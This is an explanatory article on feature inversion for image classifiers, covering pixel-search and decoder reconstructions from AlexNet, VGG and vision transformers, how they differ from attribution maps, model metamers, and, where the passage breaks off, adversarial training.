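# Feature inversion as an explanation of image classifiers, and the problem of finding which parts of an input produced a prediction

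## What is feature inversion, and what must an explanation show?

Feature inversion is a technique for studying neural networks. A researcher takes the numbers that one layer of a network computed from an image and searches for an image that would produce the same numbers. Computer vision researchers took it up in the mid-2010s to find out how much of a picture is preserved inside an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Some later hoped to use it to explain a single prediction by pointing at the parts of the picture that led to it.

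Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) date the dominance of these networks to roughly 2012–2020 and note that transformers, a different design, have since taken over. Researchers now invert transformers too, but the basic vocabulary comes from convolutional networks.

### One photograph through a classifier

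In *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave the image classifier VGG-19 a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. The network gave "African elephant" a probability of 95.3% and "zebra" 0.2%. VGG-19 is one of a family of classifiers that Simonyan and Zisserman described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

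The network receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. VGG's filters are mostly 3 by 3, so each output in the first layer sums 27 products (nine pixels times three colours) before the constant is added. The network then sets negative results to zero.

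Sliding one filter over the whole picture produces a two-dimensional grid of numbers. The grid is called a channel, and its numbers are called features. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters often come to detect edges at some angle or contrasts between colours, while deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

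VGG-19 also shrinks the grids at five points by max-pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block and discards the other three, along with the largest value's position in the block. Each pooling halves the width and height, so 224 becomes 112, then 56, 28, 14 and 7. The last convolutional layer, conv5_4, has 512 channels of 14 by 14. The pooling layer after it, pool5, has 512 channels of 7 by 7, or 25,088 features.

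Each cell of the 7-by-7 grid corresponds only loosely to one tile of the photograph. Each feature has a receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it, and these regions grow with depth and overlap heavily. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) lists receptive fields for AlexNet, an older and smaller network. They are 11 pixels wide at the first layer and 195 pixels wide at the last pooling layer, in an image 227 pixels wide. A single deep feature can therefore depend on most of the picture.

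Three fully connected layers follow pool5, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the features in the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 features each and no spatial grid. The third outputs 1,000 class scores, one per category.

A class score can mean two things. The raw score $S_c$ for class $c$ is what the last fully connected layer computes. A final step, the softmax, converts the raw scores to probabilities that sum to one:

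$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The 95.3% and the 0.2% are scores after softmax. Because softmax uses an exponential, a gap of only about 6 between the two raw scores produces them, so the low score for "zebra" does not mean that the zebra had no effect on the network. The choice between raw and softmax scores also matters when explaining a score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) work with the raw score $S_c$ because the softmax score $P_c$ can rise merely because the raw scores of other classes fall.

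### Rebuilding an image from its features

Suppose someone keeps the 25,088 features at pool5 and throws the photograph away. Feature inversion is the attempt to get an image back from them. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote down the general form. Let $\Phi(x)$ stand for the features that the network computes from an image $x$ at the chosen layer, and let $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ be the features of the original photograph $x_0$. The reconstruction is

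$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \ell(\Phi(x), \Phi_0) + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term, the loss $\ell$, measures how far the features of a candidate image are from the target features, usually as a squared distance. The second term, $R$, is an image prior, which penalises candidates that do not look like natural images, for example because neighbouring pixels differ wildly. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prior. The original photograph appears in the formula only through its features.

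Inversion uses a prior because the features alone do not determine a single image. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five reconstructions of one photograph from the 1,000 raw class scores of a network like AlexNet. The five images differ visibly but are practically equivalent to the network. An invariance of a layer is a change to the input that leaves the layer's features the same. When a layer has many invariances, many images match the same features, and the prior is used to choose among them. *Readout Representation* (2025) therefore defines the result of inversion as the set of all inputs whose features are closest to the target.

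The number of values in a layer does not show how much information about the image the layer has lost. Pool5 holds a sixth as many values as the photograph, so some loss seems inevitable. But *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The transformer turns a 224-by-224 colour image into a 14-by-14-by-768 array of features, which has 150,528 values, exactly as many as the image. To find out whether those values still determine the picture, one has to try to rebuild it from them.

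A second way to invert features is to train a decoder, a separate network that predicts images directly from their features, as Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. The decoder learns a prior from its training images, so no one has to write one down. The aim is still to learn which information about the image a layer preserves and which it discards.

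Feature inversion can be confused with "model inversion", which usually means something else. Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, describe model inversion as synthesising images from a trained classifier without access to the original data. Their procedure starts from a random image and a target label, and adjusts the image until the classifier assigns it that label, again with a penalty for unnatural pictures. Engineers use the resulting images as training data when the real data is unavailable, for instance to compress a model. "Model inversion" also refers to privacy attacks that try to recover information about a model's training data.

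Feature inversion starts from the features of one particular photograph, and the result should resemble that photograph as closely as the layer allows. Model inversion starts from a label, such as "African elephant", and produces elephant-like patterns that do not match any actual photograph. The terms are not always kept separate, since Heo and Choi count the analysis of deep features as a branch of model inversion.

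A recent preprint, *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026), extends the term "feature inversion" to a method whose output differs from that of the technique defined above. Shu objects that the standard search ignores how the network processed the original photograph, and proposes tracing a chosen feature back through that computation. The method does not search for an image with matching features, and Shu does not judge the result by its likeness to the original.

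### Three questions that are easy to mix up

Researchers use pictures made from a network's internals to answer at least three different questions. The pictures tend to look alike to a newcomer, and papers often show them side by side.

Feature inversion tests what a layer preserves by reconstructing the input from that layer's features. For example, a reconstruction from pool5 alone might still show that the photograph held two animals, where they stood and what colour the grass was. If such a detail appears and did not come from the prior, the features must have contained it. In Du and colleagues' summary of findings for convolutional classifiers, reconstructions from the first few layers usually keep almost everything, while those from the last few keep little more than rough shapes.

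Activation maximisation shows what a unit responds to in general. A unit can be a single feature, a channel or a class score. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and changed it step by step to make the raw score of one class as high as possible, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The resulting picture shows what raises the "elephant" score, for example, often with several aspects of the animal jumbled together. They stress that it is "not specific to any particular image". The method is closely related to model inversion.

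Activation maximisation is mathematically similar to feature inversion, which may be why people confuse the two. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, run both with the same program and change only the loss term in the objective. For inversion, the loss is lower when the image's features match the given features, and for activation maximisation, it is lower when the chosen unit has a larger value.

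An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is the usual way to show which parts of an image produced a prediction. For a fixed image and class, it gives each pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to the class score. Simonyan and colleagues describe the task as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the class score. They begin with a linear classifier, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights. In a deep network, the class score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, so there is no such list of weights, and people have to decide what "contributed" should mean before they can compute it.

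Someone who asks why the network answered "elephant" is asking this last question. Feature inversion does not address it, because its formula contains no term for the class. Inverting pool5 for the photograph of the two animals gives the same reconstruction whether one wants to explain the 95.3% for "elephant" or the 0.2% for "zebra". An attribution map should generally differ between the two classes.

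A second gap is that the later layers may put almost no weight on information that a reconstruction shows is still present at pool5, such as the colour of the grass. Shu makes the general point that being able to decode something from a network does not establish that the network uses it. From the start, Mahendran and Vedaldi distinguished their aim of learning *what* information an output preserves from that of methods that study *how* the network arrives at the output.

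### The problem as posed in 2018

Du and colleagues at Texas A&M University wanted to get from the first question to the third. They thought that methods that use only the input and output waste the information in the layers between, and that inversion could make use of it. But they wrote that the reconstructions are "relatively rough and obscure for delicate interpretations", and that it "remains challenging to automatically extract the contributing factors for prediction" from the input by inversion.

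Solving the first complaint would not solve the second, although Du and colleagues state them in consecutive sentences as if they were one difficulty. If an inversion method returned the elephant photograph pixel for pixel, nothing would be rough or obscure, but the copy would not show whether the elephant's ear or the sky led to the prediction. A crude map of 14 by 14 cells could show this well if the right cells lit up. Better reconstructions are useful for what they reveal about a layer, but it is hard to see how sharpness alone could explain a prediction. An explanation has to connect the image to the class score, and guided feature inversion, the method they went on to propose, adds a separate step to do this.

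They also describe the contributing factors as "the location for the target object", which assumes that explaining "African elephant" means finding the elephant. Simonyan and colleagues had already written that one can expect the most influential pixels to correspond to the object's location, though they warned that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of the object.

The results in the 2018 paper fit poorly with this assumption. In the photograph of the two animals, the paper reports that its maps highlight only part of each animal, namely the elephant's head, ears and nose and the zebra's body. In another example, the network predicts "ski" with 98.2% confidence, and the map highlights the skis, the poles and a helmet, which is not part of a ski. If these maps correctly show what the network used, the evidence for a class can be smaller than the object and can also lie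 outside it. If they don't, highlighting regions near the object does little to make them better explanations.

An explanation of this kind has to show which parts of this photograph the network relied on for this class score. It is called faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it plausible. Du and colleagues note with approval that their maps are consistent with how humans tell elephants from zebras, but this is evidence of plausibility. Their main numerical test also leans toward plausibility. They draw a rectangle around the highlighted region and count a success when it overlaps sufficiently with a rectangle that human annotators drew around the object. A map that marked only the elephant's ear would fail that test even if the network had used only the ear.

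## How is an image rebuilt from a layer's features?

Later research builds on two early methods of inverting features. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote a program that changes an image's pixels little by little until the network computes nearly the target features from it. In 2015 Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder that turns features into an image in a single pass. Both teams worked on AlexNet, so their results are comparable, and the images they got from its last layers differ even in the colour of the object. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) divides the whole literature into optimisation-based methods, like the first, and learning-based methods, like the second.

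### Searching for an image with the right features

The search begins with an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network and compares the resulting features with the target features $\Phi_0$. It then uses backpropagation to work out how to change each pixel to reduce the mismatch. Training normally uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The program moves all the pixels a small step in that direction and repeats the process. Mahendran and Vedaldi let it run for a few hundred steps, then cut the step size tenfold and continued until the image settled.

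At each step the program tries to lower the sum of three terms:

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}\;+\;\lambda_\alpha\,\|x\|_\alpha^\alpha\;+\;\lambda_V\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

The first term is the mismatch between features. Dividing by the size of the target puts all layers on one scale, where a perfect match scores 0 and all-zero features score 1. The program stores the candidate image $x$ at a reduced scale, and the constant $\sigma$ brings it back to the range of pixel values the network expects. The other two terms are the image prior, with weights $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_V$.

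The second term penalises extreme intensities. It raises the size of each pixel value, measured from the mean, to the power $\alpha$ and sums the results. With $\alpha = 6$, a pixel at twice the usual intensity adds 64 times as much to the penalty as a usual one, so the term penalises extreme pixels heavily and ordinary ones very little. Matching the features does not always rule out extreme intensities. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out in their extended 2015 paper that some networks contain layers that normalise the features, and in such a network stretching the whole range of pixel values leaves the output unchanged.

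The third term is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Its exponent $\beta$ sets how heavily large differences are penalised relative to small ones. Suppose a row of pixels rises from 0 (black) to 1 (white), either in one jump of 1 or in a gradual ramp of ten steps of 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 in both cases. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but each small step adds only 0.01, so the penalty for the ramp is 0.1. Minimising the penalty then turns edges into ramps wherever the features allow it, which makes the image blurry.

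Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$, which preserves sharp edges, filled their reconstructions with isolated spikes. Because of pooling and other kinds of subsampling, the features constrain the image much more tightly at some positions than at others, and the penalty determines the values in between. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty for a patch that differs from its surroundings is roughly the size of the difference times the length of the patch's boundary. A dot has hardly any boundary, so the penalty is lowest for a flat image with a dot at each position where the features require a particular value. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalty on the steep sides of a dot and spreads the change over the surrounding region. At $\beta = 2$ the spikes disappeared, but the image looked washed out. Lowering $\beta$ below 1 would match the statistics of real photographs better, but it makes the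 spikes worse.

They settled on $\beta = 2$, and acknowledge in a footnote to the 2015 paper that this makes the penalty a quadratic one on differences rather than total variation in the strict sense. The trade-off was familiar from image restoration. In *A bi-level view of inpainting*, Chen, Ranftl and Pock (2014) rebuilt pictures from about 5% of their pixels, and they note that quadratic penalties over-smooth edges while exact total variation produces patches of constant colour. Some of the blur in these reconstructions therefore comes from the choice of exponent rather than from the network.

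The 2015 paper adds a trick called jitter, which Mahendran and Vedaldi took from a group at Google. Shifting the image by a few random pixels before each step keeps the search from relying on the exact alignment between the image and the network's sampling grid, and generally produces crisper results.

### What the search recovered from AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8, the last of which outputs the 1,000 raw class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi also counted pooling and similar operations as separate layers, for a total of 20, and inverted each layer for 100 photographs that were not used to train AlexNet.

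The reported error for each photograph was the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, divided by the average distance between the features of two different test photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the reconstruction was no closer to the original than a different photograph typically is. At the preferred settings, the average error was 10.0% at conv1, 19.0% at pool5 (the last pooling layer) and 8.5% at fc8.

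The reconstructions from the first few layers are close to photographs of the original. Those from the later convolutional layers are still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. Those from the fully connected layers break up into parts that are similar but not identical to those of the original. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from fc7 and fc8 contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

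A low error does not mean that a layer preserves the image's detail. The 8.5% error at fc8 is the lowest of the three layers, lower even than conv1's, but it measures only the difference between two lists of 1,000 raw class scores. The flamingo reconstruction gets almost the same scores as the photograph, although it shows scattered flamingo parts and has lost most of the detail.

Mahendran and Vedaldi set the weight of the smoothing penalty, $\lambda_V$, to 0.5 for the first six layers, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. They chose these weights partly by eye, because they wanted images that people could make sense of. At fc8, the weakest setting reduced the error from 8.5% to 5.3% but produced images with "barely any resemblance to a natural image". At conv1, the strongest setting raised the error from 10.0% to 40.8%, presumably because conv1's features determine the fine detail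 of the image, which a heavy smoothing penalty suppresses.

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi explained that they wanted images that look different from the photograph but produce the same features, because such images reveal the layer's invariances. The distance between features is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

The 2015 paper also checks the method in three ways. The first check was whether AlexNet assigned each reconstruction to the same class as the original. With a suitable weight on the prior, it did so for more than 80% of reconstructions in most cases, including ones that look odd to a person. The second check repeated the search from 24 different noise images per photograph. Except at the strongest prior, the errors varied by only about 0.02, which suggests that the resulting images differ because of real ambiguities rather than failed searches. In the third check, 13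 people compared pairs of reconstructions and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some prior at every layer, and a strong one for the deepest layers.

The same paper inverts VGG-16, a slightly shallower version of the VGG-19 network that classified the elephant and the zebra. Detail disappears more gradually across its layers than across AlexNet's. The last three convolutional layers of VGG-16 give reconstructions much like those from AlexNet's conv5, but with finer details such as the eyes and nose of a fox. Reconstructions from fc7 again contain repeated parts, which tend to be enlarged. A monkey's eye is about 20% bigger than in the original, and the patches of an abstract painting are about 70% bigger.

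Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted just the central 5-by-5 window of each channel in a layer. The prior flattens every region of the image that these features do not depend on, so the remaining detail shows the area they do depend on. In some cases this area was much smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox left AlexNet unchanged and trained a separate decoder network for each layer. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet, stored the layer's features, and trained the decoder to predict each photograph from its features. The decoder for fc8 passes the 1,000 raw class scores through three fully connected layers of 4,096 features each and rearranges the result into 256 grids of 4 by 4. Five further layers each double the width and height and apply a convolution, producing a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels.

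Training lowers the squared difference between the pixels of the photograph $x$ and those of the decoder's output $f(\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for the features. The function that makes this error as small as possible on average is

$$\hat f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \phi = \phi_0\,]$$

which is the average of all natural images that have the features $\phi_0$, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected pre-image, a pre-image being any image that produces the given features.

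A single pixel shows where the average comes from. If half of the photographs with certain features have a white pixel (1) at some position and the other half have a black one (0), a decoder that always outputs white has a squared error of 0 for half of them and 1 for the rest, or 0.5 on average. A decoder that always outputs mid-grey (0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 for every photograph. Grey therefore has the lower average error, even though none of the photographs is grey at that position.

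The blur in these images therefore shows what the features leave open. The decoder's output is sharp where the features determine a property of the image, because all the photographs in the average agree on it, and blurred where they don't. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the amount of blur as a measure of invariance. However, an average of many photographs may not look like a photograph, and it is not guaranteed to have the features $\phi_0$ itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised a related objection to decoders. A range of individual images may be more useful than one average for learning what a layer leaves open.

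The prior that a decoder learns is much richer than a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this most clearly with HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), an older, hand-designed type of feature. They computed HOG features from greyscale images, so the features held no colour, and trained a decoder to predict the colour photograph. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left other areas grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. A green lawn in a decoder's output is therefore weak evidence that the features contained green.

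For AlexNet they have better evidence. They took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to make a green and a blue version, and inverted the fc8 features of each. The decoder recovered the colours. A prior learned from ordinary photographs would hardly guess a blue apple, so the raw class scores must carry information about colour. (They also repeated the inversion with the five largest scores removed, which bears on what the scores are used for.)

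The images that the decoders rebuild from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the originals, though deeper layers give less fine detail. Quality drops noticeably between conv5 and fc6. The images from fc7 and fc8 are blurred, but they still have the right colours and show the large objects in roughly the right places.

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error between pixels, again as a share of the average distance between two test images, and describe the error at fc6 as roughly twice that at conv5. A table in their 2016 paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, shows a smaller rise for the same method, from 35% to 51%, or about one and a half times. In both papers "conv5" includes the pooling that follows it, so the rise occurs across a single fully connected layer.

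To test whether any network with AlexNet's architecture would lose as much of the image, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders that used this architecture for the first half. They trained it together with the decoder, solely to reproduce the image. From conv5, the autoencoder rebuilt the input almost perfectly. From the fully connected layers, its images were blurred because those layers are small, but they were far less blurred than those rebuilt using AlexNet's original weights. Features of the same size can evidently hold much more of the image than AlexNet's do. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the difference as an estimate of how much information AlexNet loses because it was trained for classification and not reconstruction.

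A trained decoder is about 1,200 times faster than the search, taking about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor against 6 seconds. The 6-second figure is approximate. Mahendran and Vedaldi timed their program at 60 seconds on an ordinary processor when inverting HOG, and reported a tenfold speed-up on a graphics processor. In 2015 they reported times on an ordinary processor ranging from a few seconds for shallow layers to a few minutes for deep ones. The 5 milliseconds exclude training, which took between 15 and 60 passes through the training photographs for each decoder, so the search is faster for someone who wants to invert one photograph at one layer. The decoder also does not need gradients, so it can invert features that backpropagation cannot handle.

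### Feature error against pixel error

The 2016 paper compares the two methods on AlexNet. The table gives percentages, and 100% again means no better than a randomly chosen test image.

| Layer | Search: feature error | Search: pixel error | Decoder: pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5, after pooling | 19 | 71 | 35 |
| fc6 | 19 | 80 | 51 |
| fc7 | 16 | 82 | 56 |
| fc8 | 9 | 84 | 58 |

Between conv5 and fc8, the search's feature error falls from 19% to 9%, while its pixel error rises from 71% to 84%, close to the error an unrelated photograph would give. The decoder's pixel error is much lower at every layer.

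The table has no feature errors for the 2015 decoders, but Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained a somewhat larger decoder for fc6 on pixel error alone, which had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. At the same layer, the search had a pixel error of 80% and a feature error of 19%. So although the decoder's image looks more like the original in colour and layout, it produces quite different features in AlexNet. This difference was also visible when they fed the decoder's image back into AlexNet, decoded the new features, and repeated the process, because the images quickly moved away from the original.

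The two methods approximate different inverses of $\Phi$. The search looks for an image whose features match the given ones, while the decoder tries to recover the original image from its features. If every image had unique features, the two inverses would be the same. They differ at the late layers of a classifier, where many images share nearly the same features.

This explains a disagreement about what the late layers contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox wrote that in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from higher layers, which are sharper than their own, "the color and position are completely lost". The decoder recovers both from fc8, although the search alone would suggest that fc8 had discarded them. The apple example makes it unlikely that the colour came from the prior. The fc8 features probably narrow down colour and position among natural photographs, but not among all the images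 the search can reach. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels doesn't exclude a flamingo in three pieces or an animal in the wrong colour, and the remaining feature error of 9% leaves room for such mistakes.

Colour is another case in which an effect of the method is easily mistaken for a property of the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in many reconstructions from deep layers. They thought these were probably intrinsic to the networks, since their prior treats all colour channels alike. This is a fair reason to doubt that the prior caused the green, but the features could still contain better information about colour, and Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered such information from AlexNet with their decoder.

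Pixel error has its own weakness, which Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate with zebra stripes. If a pattern of black and white stripes shifts by the width of one stripe, every pixel is wrong, although the pattern looks the same. Plain grey would have only half the error. The 84% for the search at fc8 partly reflects this, since a sharp image with displaced details has a higher error than a blur. A decoder can likewise achieve a low pixel error by blurring uncertain details.

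In 2016 they addressed this by training a decoder on both the pixel error and the feature error, plus a third term from a network that learns to tell decoded images from real photographs. The decoder lowers this term by producing images that the network classifies as real. At fc6 the combined method had a pixel error of 55% and a feature error of 48%. Neither error was the lowest among the methods compared, but the images look sharp and keep the main colours and positions. When they removed the feature error and kept the other two terms, the images were still sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph. The same AlexNet fc6 features can therefore produce misplaced parts, a blur in the right colours, a clean-looking picture or an invented object, depending on what the method optimises for.

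### The same two methods on newer networks

Researchers still use both approaches, with the same compromises. *Hypersolid* (2026) inverts an image encoder by gradient descent on the pixels with a total-variation penalty. The penalty sums the absolute differences between neighboring pixels, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The search starts from an image of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it in stages to 224 by 224, with 4,000 steps at each of five sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a few hundred steps in total.

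*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* trains a decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimize squared pixel error. It compares SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of encoders with nearly the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained on tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of an image. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were better at all four image sizes tested. The paper scores each reconstruction by comparing an encoder's outputs for it and for the original image, rather than by the pixel error used in training.

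In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues consider the search computationally demanding and sensitive to the choice of prior. They also object that each layer needs a new decoder, and that the decoders grow with depth. If a network has ten stages of equal size and each decoder is as large as the part it inverts, the ten decoders together are five and a half times the size of the network. They instead train a small decoder for each stage that predicts only the features of the stage before, and chain these decoders together to rebuild the image. Together, the small decoders are about the size of the network.

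Of the several vision transformers tested, ViT, an image classifier, gave reconstructions that stayed fairly faithful through all its stages, unlike those from AlexNet. Reconstructions from DETR, a network that locates objects in a scene, became blurred early, and in the later stages their colours shifted and the background faded. From DETR's decoder stage onward, the reconstructions had a higher pixel error than the average image of the whole dataset, which is grey and featureless. A single reconstruction network trained directly on pixel error should not do worse than that average image, but a chain of them can, because only the last is trained on pixel error. The reconstructions still showed recognisable structure from the objects in the scene, which the grey image lacked despite its lower error.

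## Why are reconstructions from deep layers rough?

Deep layers discard some of a photograph's detail, and inversion methods differ in what they put in its place, so both affect how a reconstruction looks. If grass comes out as a green smear, the features may no longer determine where the blades were, or the method may have failed to recover positions that the features still determine.

### Small grids

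AlexNet takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. Its last pooling layer has 256 channels of 6 by 6, or 9,216 features, about 6% as many. In VGG-19, neighbouring cells of the last 7-by-7 grid are 32 pixels apart in the image. An elephant's eyelash can move several pixels and stay within the same cell, so the coarse grid may seem to explain the roughness.

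But each cell holds one number per channel, and together these numbers can encode where an edge runs inside the cell's region. Dosovitskiy and Brox's autoencoders rebuilt near-perfect images from conv5's 6-by-6 grid, so the grid's size can't fully explain the roughness.

Oddly, the autoencoders' error was quite high at conv1, the layer closest to the image, and lowest at conv4. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the high error to conv1's filters, which move four pixels at a time, and to the max-pooling that follows. When they removed the four-pixel step, the error fell a great deal. The deeper autoencoders lose the same detail at conv1, but Dosovitskiy and Brox think they produce slightly sharper images because they have more layers in which to learn an image prior. A later layer can therefore give a better picture without containing any more of the original.

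### Many images with the same features

A layer with fewer numbers than the image has to give the same features to many different images. For a small change $\delta$ to the pixels, the features change by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. At AlexNet's last pooling layer this matrix has 9,216 rows and 154,587 columns, so

$$\dim\{\delta : J\delta = 0\} \;\ge\; 154{,}587 - 9{,}216 = 145{,}371$$

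The pixels can change slightly in at least 145,371 independent directions while the features, to a first approximation, stay the same. Most of these directions presumably lead to speckle that no camera would record. The count doesn't measure how many photographs share the same features, which could be very few.

Mahendran and Vedaldi discuss a similar puzzle about SIFT, an older, hand-designed type of feature. Some researchers had rebuilt recognisable pictures from SIFT features, while others had shown that adding a little noise could make any two images nearly identical in SIFT features. They point out that this noise has to be a finely structured pattern that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. The features can therefore narrow down the original image well among photographs but poorly among all possible grids of pixels.

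Suppose an image has two pixels, and a thin bright line always falls on either the left or the right one, with equal probability. The image is then $[1,0]$ or $[0,1]$. Max-pooling returns 1 in both cases, so the feature records that there is a line but not which pixel it is in.

A decoder trained on squared pixel error has to give one answer $[a,b]$ for both cases. Its expected error is

$$E(a,b) = \tfrac12\big[(a-1)^2 + b^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[a^2 + (b-1)^2\big]$$

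which is smallest at $[0.5, 0.5]$, where it equals 0.5. Choosing $[1,0]$ every time would give an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. The decoder therefore does best by painting a grey band two pixels wide. The band matches neither of the possible images, and it doesn't have the right feature either, since pooling $[0.5,0.5]$ gives 0.5 and not 1.

A search for matching features goes wrong in a different way. Every pair whose larger value is 1 matches perfectly, including $[1,1]$, $[1,0.3]$ and $[1,-50]$. If the search starts from the noise $[0.2,0.6]$, only the larger pixel affects the feature, so the program raises 0.6 to 1 and leaves 0.2 unchanged. The result, $[0.2,1]$, still contains part of the starting noise. Adding a penalty on differences between neighbours changes the result to $[1,1]$, which has no feature error and no penalty but turns the thin line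 into a thick one.

### Matching features without an image prior

With a weak smoothness penalty, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search matched the fc8 features more closely, but the image stopped looking natural. They took this as confirmation that these networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning images that look nothing like a photograph but have nearly the same features as one.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measured how unnatural such images are by showing them to people. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Feather and colleagues call an image a "model metamer" if it has nearly the same features as a given photograph at some layer of a network. To make one, they started from noise and ran 24,000 steps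 of gradient descent with no image prior. They kept an image only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and its features matched the photograph's more closely than chance would allow, judged against a million random pairs of images. Every later layer depends only on the matched one, so the later features and class scores match as well.

Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories such as "bear" or "truck", so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. On ordinary photographs, they did at least about as well as people in an earlier laboratory version of the task, who got 89% right. On metamers, their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was near chance for the latest layers. This happened with all ten classifiers tested, five standard ones and five pretrained on larger datasets. Many of the late-layer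 metamers look like plain noise, and Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's answers to them.

A failed search is an unlikely explanation for this, because the features of the metamers generally had correlations close to 1 with those of the photographs, and small differences in the quality of the match did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Training on labels doesn't explain it either, because networks trained without labels gave much the same result.

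A good part of what makes these images unrecognisable comes from quirks of the particular network rather than the demands of the task. A network that has to recognise an elephant in any pose should ignore the pose, and a picture that varies in such respects could look strange. If that were the whole explanation, other classifiers would ignore the same things and still recognise the images. But when Feather and colleagues showed the late metamers of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional classifier, to 28 other networks, those networks generally misclassified them.

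Feather and colleagues left out priors on purpose, because a prior hides the difference they wanted to measure. To check how much it hides, they added Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties to the search on AlexNet. The metamers became easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs, and their features matched less well. At the first layer tested, only 2 of 400 images matched closely enough to pass under the strongest smoothness penalty. The relatively clean pictures in the inversion literature are therefore partly a result of penalties that reduce accuracy.

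Finding an unrecognisable metamer doesn't rule out recognisable ones. The original photograph matches its own features, and other natural-looking matches may exist. A search from noise ends at an unrecognisable match either because such matches are so numerous or because they are easy to reach from noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample the matching images evenly. This could distort comparisons between networks, though the finding that unrecognisable matches exist still holds.

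### The same size of network, trained differently

The search can also start from a second photograph. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) changed the pixels of a source photograph to make its features in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 match those of an unrelated target photograph. With a normally trained network, the result had nearly the target's features but still looked almost exactly like the source. Similarly, in the two-pixel search, the pixel that didn't matter kept its starting value.

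Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a network that had gone through adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the classification error $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after the worst possible small change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

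Here $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In practice, training alternates between finding a harmful change to an image and adjusting the weights so that the classifier still labels the changed image correctly. The purpose is normally security, because a change too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image.

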